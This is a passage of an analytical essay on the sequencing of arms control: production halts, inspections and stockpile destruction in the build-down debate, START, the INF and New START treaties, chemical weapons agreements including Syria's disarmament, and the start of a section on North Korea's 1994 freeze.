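If a country with 8,800 warheads retired two old ones for each new one, it would reach 5,000 after adding 3,800 and retiring 7,600. If it retired three old ones for every two new ones, it would run out of old warheads after adding about 5,870 new ones, and could then reach 5,000 only by retiring new ones too.

Under Senator Cohen's proposal, a country that built nothing new would not have to reduce at all. Ronald Lehman, a Defense Department official, thought this would favour the Soviet Union, which had just modernised its missiles. In *Senator Cohen's Arms Control Proposal*, Lehman calculated that if the rule applied to missiles and bombers, the planned American programmes would reduce the US total to 1,443, while the Soviet Union could stay at about 2,400. If it applied to bombs and warheads, 1,080 new cruise missiles would require the Air Force to give up 2,160 of its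 2,212 existing bomber weapons.

The administration responded by adding a compulsory yearly reduction. Under the White House's *U.S. Approach to START Negotiations* (1983), each side would reduce its missile warheads by about 5 percent of the starting total every year until it reached 5,000. A side starting with 8,800 warheads would give up 440 a year for between eight and nine years. The exchange ratios would apply whenever they required a larger reduction. Each side would give up two old warheads for every new one on a land-based missile with several warheads, and three for every two new ones on submarine missiles. Putting new warheads at sea, where they were harder to attack, therefore meant giving up fewer old ones.

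The table shows what the United States would have had to do in one year.

| New warheads deployed | Net reduction under the ratio | Net reduction required | Old warheads retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 440 | 440 |
| 192 on one Trident submarine | 96 | 440 | 632 |
| 1,000 on 100 MX missiles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour that the MX would be the least attractive weapon to build under a real build-down, because its 1,000 vulnerable warheads would replace 2,000 that were more likely to survive an attack. William Van Cleave, a former Reagan adviser, agreed about the MX but thought the build-down itself was a bad idea, because a smaller arsenal could be more vulnerable if a country kept the wrong weapons.

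The build-down did not require checking that production had stopped, but inspectors would have had to decide which weapons were new. The Soviet Union could have improved an existing missile without any visible change and claimed that it owed no reductions. In his September paper, Clark therefore preferred the fixed yearly reduction, and the White House held back a detailed proposal on ratios until officials had worked out definitions and rules for verification. Officials also avoided counting warheads directly by assuming that each missile carried a set number.

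The administration had political reasons to adopt the idea. According to the same paper, officials expected to need some form of build-down to keep support in Congress for new weapons, and the American negotiating position required no fundamental changes. The two governments never tested the plan, because the START talks broke up that December and the Soviet Union refused to set a date for resuming them.

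### The reductions of the 1990s

In START, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on large reductions without first agreeing on a freeze. Supporters of Reagan's approach could also point to the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated the intermediate-range missiles in Europe after the United States had deployed the kind of missile a freeze would have stopped.

It is much less clear that the new American weapons caused the reductions. Between the freeze debate and START, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Cold War ended. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that also studied nuclear arsenals, expected the weapons retired under START to be ones already due for retirement, and expected that neither country could afford to keep its existing forces. The speed of the reductions fits this explanation. By 1996, five years before the deadline, the United States had made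 99 percent of the required cuts in missiles and bombers, and Russia and the other former Soviet states had made 82 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Freeze supporters can also make a good argument from the warhead counts. The Natural Resources Defense Council calculated that START would reduce the two countries' strategic warheads from 23,300 in 1990 to 16,000 in 1998. The Soviet Union would have 7,000 of these, about as many as it had in 1980, when Forsberg published her proposal. A freeze that year would have prevented the Soviet build-up that START later reversed. But it would have left the older weapons in place, including the heavy Soviet missiles that worried American planners most and that START cut by half.

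The critics were right that warheads would be hard to verify. As Pomper and colleagues explain, the treaties that followed mostly limited missiles and other delivery systems, and in 2024 researchers were still designing ways to track the warheads themselves. The two countries eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons and producing fissile material for them, two of the main parts of Forsberg's freeze, but through separate decisions and when they already had far more weapons than they needed.

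The Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) revived the proposal, asking all nuclear-armed states for a "mutual and verifiable halt". Forsberg had argued that a freeze would not leave either superpower behind the other. That argument does not apply to a halt by all nuclear-armed states, because most of them have far fewer weapons than Russia or the United States.

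## How the INF Treaty put a production ban, inspections and elimination on one timetable

The United States and the Soviet Union spent the early 1980s arguing over whether to halt or reduce first. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they agreed to start both on the same day and to admit inspectors a month later. The treaty eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It stayed in force for 31 years, although inspections ended after 13. The limits in New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, also outlasted its inspections.

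### The timetable

Most deadlines in the treaty (text in Reagan Library, 1987) run from 1 June 1988, when it entered into force. "Shorter-range" missiles had ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and "intermediate-range" missiles flew farther.

| Date | Halt and inspections | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 1987 (signature) | Each side declares its missiles and sites as of 1 November | No reductions yet |
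| 1 June 1988 (entry into force) | Ban on production and flight tests begins | Elimination begins |
| 1 July 1988 (30 days) | Updated declarations due; baseline inspections and gate monitoring can begin | No missiles allowed at production plants or test ranges |
| 30 August 1988 (90 days) | Baseline inspections end; short-notice inspections can begin | All deployed shorter-range missiles at elimination sites |
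| End of November 1989 (18 months) | Inspections continue | No shorter-range missiles left |
| 1 November 1990 (29 months) | Inspections continue | Each side's intermediate-range missiles carry at most 200 warheads |
| 1 June 1991 (three years) | Inspections continue | No intermediate-range missiles left |
| 1 June 2001 (13 years) | Inspections end; the ban continues | None allowed |

The production ban went unverified for only about a month, because the two governments had used the wait for ratification to prepare. President Ronald Reagan ordered the creation of an inspection agency in January 1988 (Harahan, 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). American and Soviet officials held technical talks in March, April and May, and the agency scheduled mock inspections that spring. If the ban had begun at signature, it would have gone unverified for almost seven months. At a hypothetical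 rate of 60 missiles a year, a state that cheated would gain five missiles in one month and 35 in seven.

Delaying the production ban until the treaty entered into force did little harm. Either side could legally build missiles between signature and entry into force, but it would have to destroy them within three years, so neither had much reason to rush production.

The 1961 principles had called for a review before each new stage, but the INF Treaty's deadlines were fixed in advance and applied whether or not the parties were satisfied. The Soviet Union destroyed its first missile on 22 July 1988, while American inspectors were still checking the baseline declaration. A government that suspected cheating could complain to a joint commission or withdraw with six months' notice.

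The ceiling at 29 months kept either side from leaving most of the destruction until the end. Each side was limited to 200 warheads, so the United States could keep 200 single-warhead missiles but the Soviet Union could keep only 66 of its SS-20s, which carried three warheads each. After two years the Soviet Union still had 200 SS-20s and had to destroy at least 134 of them in the next five months.

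### What the two sides destroyed

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s and 957 shorter-range missiles. The American total consisted of 234 Pershing II ballistic missiles, 443 cruise missiles and 169 older Pershing IAs. While American inspectors watched, Soviet crews blew up most of the SS-20s and destroyed 72 others by launching them. Each country could remove the nuclear device and guidance parts before a missile reached the elimination site, so the treaty did not necessarily reduce the number of nuclear devices.

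American inspectors could visit 130 Soviet sites, and Soviet inspectors could visit 31 American ones. In July and August 1988, the Americans carried out 114 baseline inspections. Inspectors from both sides recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items on the declared lists, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

These inspections could not show that the lists were complete, because inspectors could go only to the agreed sites. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American inspection agency, said that the treaty did not create "an anytime/anywhere regime". A few hidden missiles would probably have mattered little compared with the two countries' other nuclear weapons, and the ban on flight tests would have made it harder to keep old missiles reliable.

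The total ban avoided the 1961 dispute over whether inspectors could count the weapons a state kept, because neither side would keep any.

### Monitoring the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The production ban was harder to check because the Soviet missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, stayed open. The plant had assembled SS-20s, but it also made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF Treaty did not cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the first stages of the two missiles were physically similar. The missiles also travelled in similar canisters and railcars, so satellite photographs of a railcar leaving Votkinsk could not show which missile was inside.

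Under the treaty, only one stage of a permitted missile could look like a stage of a banned missile, so inspectors could look for differences in the rest of it. The permitted SS-25 had three stages and the banned SS-20 had two, and the second stage of the SS-25 was 20 centimetres longer.

Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night. They patrolled the perimeter but could not go inside. They could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold an SS-20, and the treaty gave them the right to make an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile and look inside its open canister. If $n$ missiles leave the plant in a year and $k$ of them are banned, the chance of finding at least one banned missile in eight random checks is

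$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-k}{8}}{\binom{n}{8}}.$$

If 80 missiles leave in a year, a single banned missile among them has a 10 percent chance of discovery. If ten are banned, the chance of finding at least one is 67 percent. The openings alone were weak protection against a single violation but fairly good protection against renewed production on a useful scale.

The first 24 American inspectors reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah, the same day. The United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the treaty let the Soviets monitor a former production site instead. The Hercules plant at Magna had made Pershing II rocket motors until June 1987 and still made other motors. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and the Soviets could stop and measure those large enough to carry a Pershing first stage. Magna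 was less useful for verification than Votkinsk, but the Soviet Union might not have accepted permanent inspectors without the same right.

The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, called CargoScan, was late. The treaty required the Soviet Union to enable the Americans to set up a permanent monitoring system within six months, but by February 1990 the two sides were still arguing about safety and data storage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant on 1 March, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. It waited under guard until 9 March, when plant officials announced that they would move it. The Americans looked inside the canister, but two more railcars left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both sides spent five days at the plant, and by the end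 of the month the scanner was working.

The production ban was in force for almost 22 months before every agreed verification tool was in use. But inspectors had been measuring railcars since the summer of 1988, so cheating would already have risked discovery. The delay did the most harm in Washington, where treaty opponents such as Senator Jesse Helms cited it as evidence that nobody could verify peace, according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*.

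After the dispute over CargoScan, another arose at Votkinsk in December 1993, when Russia moved what it called a training model of a new long-range missile out of the plant and refused a full inspection. The 1995 American compliance report, quoted in *From the Archive* (2026), recorded the refusal.

### Whether the American deployments produced the treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was replacing its old medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, accurate and able to reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO governments decided to seek negotiations and to deploy 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing IIs starting in December 1983. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* recounts that Moscow at first refused to talk unless NATO cancelled the deployment, but had dropped this condition by July 1980. In November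 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would give up its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and their predecessors.

NATO did not pause its deployment during the talks, because a halt before the end of 1983 would have left no comparable American missiles deployed against the SS-20s. The American negotiators would have had only planned missiles to trade for existing ones. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, and there were no INF talks in 1984. The deployments continued after talks resumed in 1985. By the signing, the United States had deployed 108 Pershing IIs and 256 cruise missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*.

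Supporters of the deployment can point out that the Soviet Union eventually accepted something close to the zero option and gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The Pershing II frightened Soviet leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, described it as "a gun pressed to our temple", according to Savranskaya and Blanton in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. They also find that the Soviet General Staff drafted the disarmament plan Gorbachev announced in January 1986, partly to remove the Pershing IIs from Europe.

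This explanation fits the timing less well. The deployment first led to the walkout, and the treaty came four years later, under a new Soviet leader who wanted to end an arms race that he thought was ruining his country's economy. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" and made Moscow dig in. Soviet military thinking had also begun to change before NATO's decision. Studies for the General Staff in 1968 and 1972 had concluded that an army could not advance across a nuclear battlefield as Soviet plans required.

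Gorbachev also conceded more than he needed to if his only aim was to remove the Pershing IIs. He gave up 957 shorter-range missiles in exchange for 169, including the modern SS-23, which his generals wanted to keep. The deployments therefore explain well why the Soviet Union wanted a treaty on these missiles, but they explain poorly why it agreed when it did and on such unequal terms. Dobrynin had his own reasons to play down American pressure, but his account fits the years of deadlock.

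On-site inspection probably depended even more on the change of leader. The United States had sought it for over 30 years. Gorbachev accepted it in principle at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, and by July 1987 his negotiators had agreed to data exchanges, inspections of missile sites and observation of the eliminations.

### The collapse of the INF Treaty

In July 2014, 13 years after the inspections ended, the United States announced that Russia had violated the treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile had a banned range and accused the United States of violating the treaty itself.

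The treaty let the parties test cruise missiles from fixed launchers on land if they did not intend to base the missiles on land. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had tested the 9M729 at long range from a fixed launcher, and then at less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Neither test alone would have looked like a clear violation.

The old inspections might not have prevented this. Gate monitoring covered plants that assembled certain ballistic missiles, and short-notice visits covered only declared sites and former ones. Neither would have covered a new cruise missile built at another factory. The joint commission could not settle the matter, and Mayhew and colleagues conclude that such disputes become much harder to resolve once governments have taken public positions.

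President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that both countries suspended their participation on 2 February 2019 and that the treaty lapsed on 2 August. Russia then declared a moratorium, promising not to deploy missiles the treaty had banned where the United States had not deployed them. NATO governments put little trust in this promise because they believed that Russia had already deployed one such missile, the 9M729. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American missile deployments in Europe and Asia.

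### New START's limits without inspections

New START did not ban the production of missiles or warheads. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year until March 2020, when both suspended them because of the coronavirus pandemic. Inspections never resumed, although the two countries extended the treaty in 2021 to February 2026.

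In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, objecting to American support for Ukraine. It stopped exchanging data but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States responded that June by suspending its part in verification while also keeping to the limits, as the Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* recounts. Both governments therefore relied on national technical means for the last three years of the treaty.

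The main difficulty was counting the warheads inside each missile. An American submarine missile, for example, can carry up to eight warheads but usually carries four or five. The State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. But Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, quotes the department's "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits. The two countries had nine years of inspections before the visits stopped, so their later estimates started from figures that inspectors had checked. Such estimates would become less reliable each year.

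In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the New START limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. His foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Washington needed only to declare that it would do so. The offer did not restore inspections. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February, and Mayhew and colleagues wrote in April that nothing had replaced it.

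American critics of an extension argued that it would restrain the United States while Russia broke agreements and China expanded its arsenal. Knox thought the United States should accept it, because otherwise both countries could add warheads from storage without building new ones. The table shows her estimates.

| | Deployed before expiry | Could be added to bombers, in weeks | Could be added to submarines, in months | Could be added to land-based missiles, in years |
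|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 480 | 950 | 400 |
| Russia | 1,718 | 386 | 352 | 376 |

The starting figures are above 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. By these estimates, an unverified year would have posed little risk to the United States, because it could have responded to Russian cheating by loading more warheads than Russia could, most of them within about six months. The risk would have been greater if, as some analysts believe, Russia has thousands more warheads available than Knox's figures show. China's expansion is a better reason to refuse a long extension than a one-year extension, after which the United States would have been free to add warheads again.

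## Why chemical weapons production ended years before the stocks were destroyed

The Soviet Union announced in 1987 that it had stopped making chemical weapons, and Russia destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2017. The United States stopped production in 1990 and finished destroying its declared stock in 2023. Both took far longer than the three years the INF Treaty gave its two parties to destroy their missiles. A government can close a factory with little more than an order, but it has to build special plants to destroy nerve agent safely, often against the wishes of people living nearby. Negotiators also had reason to leave most of the destruction until late, since neither side wanted to disarm first.

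### From the halt of 1969 to binary weapons

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, the year President Richard Nixon renounced their first use. The moratorium involved no inspections, and the armed forces kept their existing weapons. The Soviet Union continued to produce chemical weapons. *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, a 1986 paper from AUSA, an association that supports the U.S. Army, called the long moratorium "counterproductive". It argued that Moscow had little incentive to give up its lead while the United States was making nothing to match it.

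The Army wanted to replace its ageing shells with binary weapons, which carry two fairly harmless chemicals in separate containers. One is in the shell from the start, and soldiers load the other just before firing. The chemicals mix in flight to form a nerve agent such as sarin. In the mid-1970s Congress refused to pay for a factory to make these weapons because it wanted to give arms control talks another year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War*.

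President Ronald Reagan wanted both a treaty and new weapons. On 16 October 1987 he sent Congress the certification it required before final assembly of the binary shells could begin (White House, 1987). The United States resumed production that year, whereas Mikhail Gorbachev had said in April that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons.

The timing partly supports the Army association's argument, since the Soviet halt came after Congress had agreed to pay for binary weapons. But Gorbachev was also making concessions on missiles and inspections in 1987, and the United States had not yet assembled any binary shells, so it is hard to know how much the American programme influenced him.

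### The plan to keep producing after a ban

In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered at the United Nations to destroy 80 percent of the American chemical weapons stock if the Soviet Union cut its own to the same level. Under the offer, the United States would raise the cut to 98 percent within eight years of a global treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms*. It would destroy the last 2 percent, about 500 tons, only when every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty.

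The following month, newspapers reported that Bush had decided to keep making binary weapons even after the treaty took effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *US to Boost Toxic Arsenal* (1989) noted that the about 40 countries negotiating the treaty in Geneva had agreed that all production should stop the day it took effect.

The U.S. Department of Defense's secret *Report on Plans for Modernizing a Substantially Reduced Binary Stockpile* (November 1989) gave its reasons for continuing to produce binary chemical weapons. Officials wanted to be able to retaliate against a chemical attack, and thought a smaller stock would deter one only if its weapons worked. Many of the old bombs no longer fitted modern aircraft. Continuing the programme would also preserve the factories and expertise needed to make more weapons if the proposed agreements failed. The report planned for about 6,600 tons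 of binary shells, rockets and bombs by 2000, which would cost about another $2.7 billion to buy. The United States would then reduce this stock to 500 tons.

This plan made sense for a country that expected to keep chemical weapons for decades, but it was a poor basis for a ban. Independent analysts warned that other countries would copy the Americans. According to an unsigned memo in the Meselson Archive, the papers of a Harvard biologist who campaigned against chemical weapons, no other country supported keeping any stock after ten years, and the American position made the treaty impossible to negotiate.

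Bush changed his position on production several times in the next few months. The Roanoke Times (1990), reprinting a Washington Post story, reported that he told Gorbachev at the Malta summit in December 1989 that American production would stop when the global ban entered into force. Gorbachev refused, because the ban was still years away and the Soviet Union would have been destroying old weapons while the United States made new ones. In the spring of 1990 the Americans offered to stop on a date that the two countries would negotiate. They had never formally asked the Geneva negotiators to permit production after the ban took effect, and in January 1990 a British minister confirmed in Hansard (1990) that the United States had not proposed any change to the immediate production ban in the draft treaty.

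Besides diplomacy, a supply shortage and Congress put pressure on the programme. In January 1990 the Army's plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, ran out of thionyl chloride, an ingredient of sarin that industry also uses in pesticides and plastics. Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990) reports that the two main American producers refused to supply more. Congress had twice denied money for producing the Bigeye, the binary bomb the military most wanted.

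### The agreement of June 1990

Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement in Washington on 1 June 1990 to stop making chemical weapons when it entered into force, without waiting for the global treaty. Both countries would start destroying their stocks by the end of 1992, destroy at least half by the end of 1999 and keep no more than 5,000 tons each after 2002. The United States had about 25,000 tons and the Soviet Union said it had up to 50,000, so the Americans would have to destroy about 20,000 tons and the Soviets as much as 45,000.

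The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990) also contains a rule for delays. If one country had trouble destroying its weapons, the other did not have to destroy its own any faster. This protected the faster country from disarming alone, but a technical problem in one country could therefore delay destruction in both.

The United States and the Soviet Union declared their baseline stocks before the halt in production. They exchanged the figures in December 1989, under a memorandum signed in Wyoming that year. Their 1990 agreement on destruction and non-production then gave inspectors access to every declared production plant, yearly visits to the declared stores, and a permanent presence at the destruction plants. The two governments promised only a few trial inspections of undeclared sites.

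This gap was serious because the Americans did not trust the Soviet figures. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Pentagon estimated the Soviet stockpile at 75,000 tons, while the Soviets had reportedly told American officials that they had about 40,000. If both reports were accurate and the Pentagon was right, the Soviet Union could have destroyed weapons under inspection until its declared stock reached the ceiling and still had 35,000 tons hidden, seven times what the agreement allowed.

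The two governments never exchanged the documents that would have brought the agreement into force. They had hoped to finish the inspection procedures by the end of 1990 but missed that date. America's Best History, a popular history website, also mentions congressional anger at the Soviet crackdown in the Baltic states and a dispute over whether the agreement needed a two-thirds Senate vote. The Soviet Union had no destruction plant ready, so it would have struggled to meet the schedule. The country broke up at the end of 1991, and the global treaty soon made a separate agreement less useful.

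American production ended anyway. In July 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney withdrew a request for $141 million to produce binary shells and bombs and prepared to mothball the factories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. A Senate aide told the newspaper that Congress would almost certainly have cancelled the programmes if Cheney had not. In May 1991 Bush dropped the plan to keep 2 percent of the stock and promised to renounce chemical retaliation once the treaty was in force. By then the United States had little military use for new chemical weapons, so it could stop making them without a binding agreement.

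### The order in the Chemical Weapons Convention

*Can Nerve Gas Leak Through a Safety Net?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, lists the last two obstacles to a global treaty as the order of destruction and how to inspect a suspicious site at short notice. Countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997 (SIPRI 1997). The table shows the main deadlines in the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The last column covers "Category 1" weapons, which include nerve agents and mustard gas.

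| Time after entry into force | Production plants | Category 1 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | All activity stops except the work needed for closure | No new weapons |
| 30 days | Declaration due, then access for inspectors | Declaration due, then access for inspectors |
| 90 days | Plants closed | |
| 1 year | Destruction of plants begins | |
| 2 years | | Destruction begins |
| 3 years | | 1 percent destroyed |
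| 5 years | | 20 percent destroyed |
| 7 years | | 45 percent destroyed |
| 10 years | All plants destroyed or converted | 100 percent destroyed |

As in the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on production could go unverified for about a month after it took effect. Most countries that had made chemical weapons had stopped long before the convention, so an honest government lost nothing by stopping at once. The plants could not legally reopen while the stocks awaited destruction.

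The schedule for the weapons had to keep any country from becoming much weaker than its rivals along the way. The text, reprinted by the South African law site acts.co.za, refers to "undiminished security during the destruction period" and a "principle of levelling out". Every possessor had to destroy the same percentages. If two countries declare stocks of $A$ and $B$ tonnes and each has destroyed a share $f$, the difference between them is

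$$(1-f)(A-B).$$

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. If both had followed the schedule exactly, and all these chemicals had been in Category 1, Russia's lead would have fallen from 12,000 tonnes to 9,600 after five years and 6,600 after seven. The ratio between their stocks would have stayed at ten to seven until the end. Equal percentage cuts are less reassuring for a country with a small stock, which may have too little left to deter anyone while a larger rival still has thousands of tonnes. France raised this problem in 1987 and asked to keep a reserve until the end of the ten years, but later dropped the idea.

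The slow start gave each country time to watch the others. A country that kept to the schedule while its rival destroyed nothing would have destroyed only 1 percent of its own stock by the end of the third year, and could then have stopped. By the seventh year it would have destroyed 45 percent, but its inspectors would have had several years' experience of the rival's plants. The slow start also gave engineers time to test their equipment.

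The disadvantage was that each country could leave 55 percent of its stock until the last three years. If Russia had done so, it would have had to destroy about 7,300 tonnes a year in that period. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to warn each other if they could not destroy 1,000 tonnes a year.

### Why Russia and the United States finished late

Russia missed the 2000 target for destroying 1 percent of its stockpile and reached it only in 2003, when the United States had already destroyed more than 20 percent of its own. The negotiators had tried to prevent such a disparity, but the United States kept destroying its weapons. It no longer relied on them to deter Russia, and even before the treaty existed, Congress had wanted to get rid of the old stock because it was obsolete and dangerous.

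Lack of money was the main obstacle to destroying the weapons in Russia, and the United States and European countries paid for part of the work. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the Bush administration could not certify Russia's commitment to arms control, which the law required for American aid to continue, and that the chemical weapons programme was among those affected. Doubts about Russia's compliance therefore threatened to delay the destruction of weapons that inspectors could already count.

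The United States had more money than Russia but faced strong local opposition to incinerators. It had destroyed about 90 percent of its stock by 2012 but needed another 11 years for the rest, mostly because communities in Colorado and Kentucky won a switch to other methods. Both countries missed the Convention's original 2007 deadline and the extension it allowed to 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

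These delays did not lead to a new chemical arms race. Inspectors knew where the declared weapons were, and neither country could reopen a declared production plant without being detected. The weapons were also getting older and harder to use. Destroying the stocks late was therefore much less dangerous than stopping production late would have been, although people living near leaking shells had to wait a long time for them to be destroyed.

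Inspectors confirmed that Russia destroyed the chemical weapons it had declared, but it is less certain that Russia had declared everything. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

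### Syria in 2013

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with the United States on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Convention. The Convention's ten-year period for destroying stocks had already ended, so the OPCW set Syria a schedule of about nine months, even though the country was in a civil war.

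| Step | Deadline | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy production, mixing and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | 31 October 2013 |
| Remove the most dangerous chemicals from Syria | 31 December 2013 | June 2014 |
| Remove the other chemicals due to leave Syria | 5 February 2014 | June 2014 |
| Destroy all declared chemicals | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |

Inspectors arrived on 1 October 2013, and within a week they were watching Syrian workers destroy the equipment with cutting torches and angle grinders. They visited 21 of the 23 declared sites that month. The other two were too dangerous to reach, but Syria said it had moved their equipment elsewhere, and inspectors checked it there. The chemicals took longer because they had to travel by road through a war zone to the port of Latakia. Foreign ships then took them to be destroyed at sea or in other countries.

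Starting with the equipment made more sense in Syria than it might have elsewhere, because most of the about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared were unmixed ingredients, much like the contents of the American binary shells. Without mixing and filling equipment, it was harder for the army to turn these ingredients into weapons while they waited for transport. The month spent on the equipment therefore reduced the danger from the chemicals during the eight more months they stayed in the country.

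### The false declaration

The schedule assumed that Syria had declared all its chemicals and equipment. In 2014 the OPCW formed a team to check the declaration, and Syria had to amend it repeatedly. One amendment added a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. By the time Assad fell in December 2024, the team had resolved only seven of the 26 questions it had raised about the declaration. Some of the remaining questions involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

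Syria declared a plant and said it had never made chemical weapons there, but inspectors concluded that Syria had produced nerve agents or put them into weapons at the site. Even a visit to a declared plant could not settle how the plant had been used before the inspectors came.

The attacks also continued, and in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible and found that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stock. Syria and Russia rejected the finding. If the investigators were right, Assad's forces had kept some of the ingredient, perhaps by hiding it before the inspectors arrived, and could still turn it into sarin.

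Even if Syria had declared 95 percent of its chemicals, inspectors could have accounted for all 1,300 declared tonnes while nearly 70 tonnes stayed hidden. The 95 percent figure is hypothetical, because nobody outside Assad's government knew the true total.

According to the same investigators, the Syrian air force also dropped chlorine from helicopters, including in 2014, while the declared chemicals were still leaving the country. Water treatment plants and other industries need chlorine, so Syria could buy it legally and did not have to declare it as a chemical weapon. The Convention forbids using chlorine to poison people, but destroying sarin plants could not stop Syria from getting it.

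Destroying the production equipment first was still useful. Assad's government lost its known plants for making nerve agents on a large scale, and replacing them would have been expensive and risky while inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies were looking for new ones. The government could have carried out many more sarin attacks than it later did if it had kept its factories and its entire 1,300-tonne stockpile. The halt did least to prevent attacks that needed only a small hidden stock. Waiting for a complete declaration would not obviously have worked better, because inspectors were still questioning the declaration more than ten years later, and the army would have kept its production equipment in the meantime.

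Destroying the equipment quickly made it harder to learn what the plants had made, because inspectors can sample intact equipment more easily than equipment that workers have cut up. A few weeks of sampling and interviews before the destruction might have exposed some of the omissions. But in October 2013 the threat of American bombing kept Assad cooperating, and nobody could be sure how long that would last.

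The government that replaced Assad let the inspectors return in 2025. Besides the sites he had declared, the OPCW had a list of more than 100 other places that might have been part of the programme. Some had been bombed or looted during the war, so the inspectors also had to rely on documents and on former employees willing to talk.

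## Freezes agreed with North Korea and Iran before their past activity was accounted for

In Syria, inspectors watched workers destroy the production equipment before anyone knew whether the government had declared all its chemicals. American and European diplomats had made similar choices about nuclear programmes in North Korea and Iran, trying first to stop the production they could see and leaving most questions about earlier work for later. North Korea made no plutonium for eight years, but it never explained how much it had made before. Iran accepted tight limits in 2013 and 2015. When Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in 2025, inspectors were still asking about its work before 2003.

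### The Agreed Framework of 1994

The dispute with North Korea began with its baseline declaration. The country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples from the plant pointed to several operations over three years. When the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored the resulting waste, the government announced that it would leave the treaty, though it later suspended the decision.

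In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor that had made the plutonium. Inspectors could have used the position of each fuel rod in the core to help work out the reactor's history, but the North Koreans removed the rods in a way that destroyed this evidence. American intelligence agencies thought the country might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The 8,000 rods held another 25 to 30 kilograms, enough for five or six more bombs if North Korea reprocessed the rods, dissolving the fuel to extract the plutonium.

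According to History News Network, North Korea had offered in July 1993 to give up its graphite reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium for weapons, in exchange for help with light-water reactors, which are less so. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework along these lines on 21 October 1994. The table is based on the terms in NTI's *Agreed Framework Text* (1994).

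| Step | Timing in the agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
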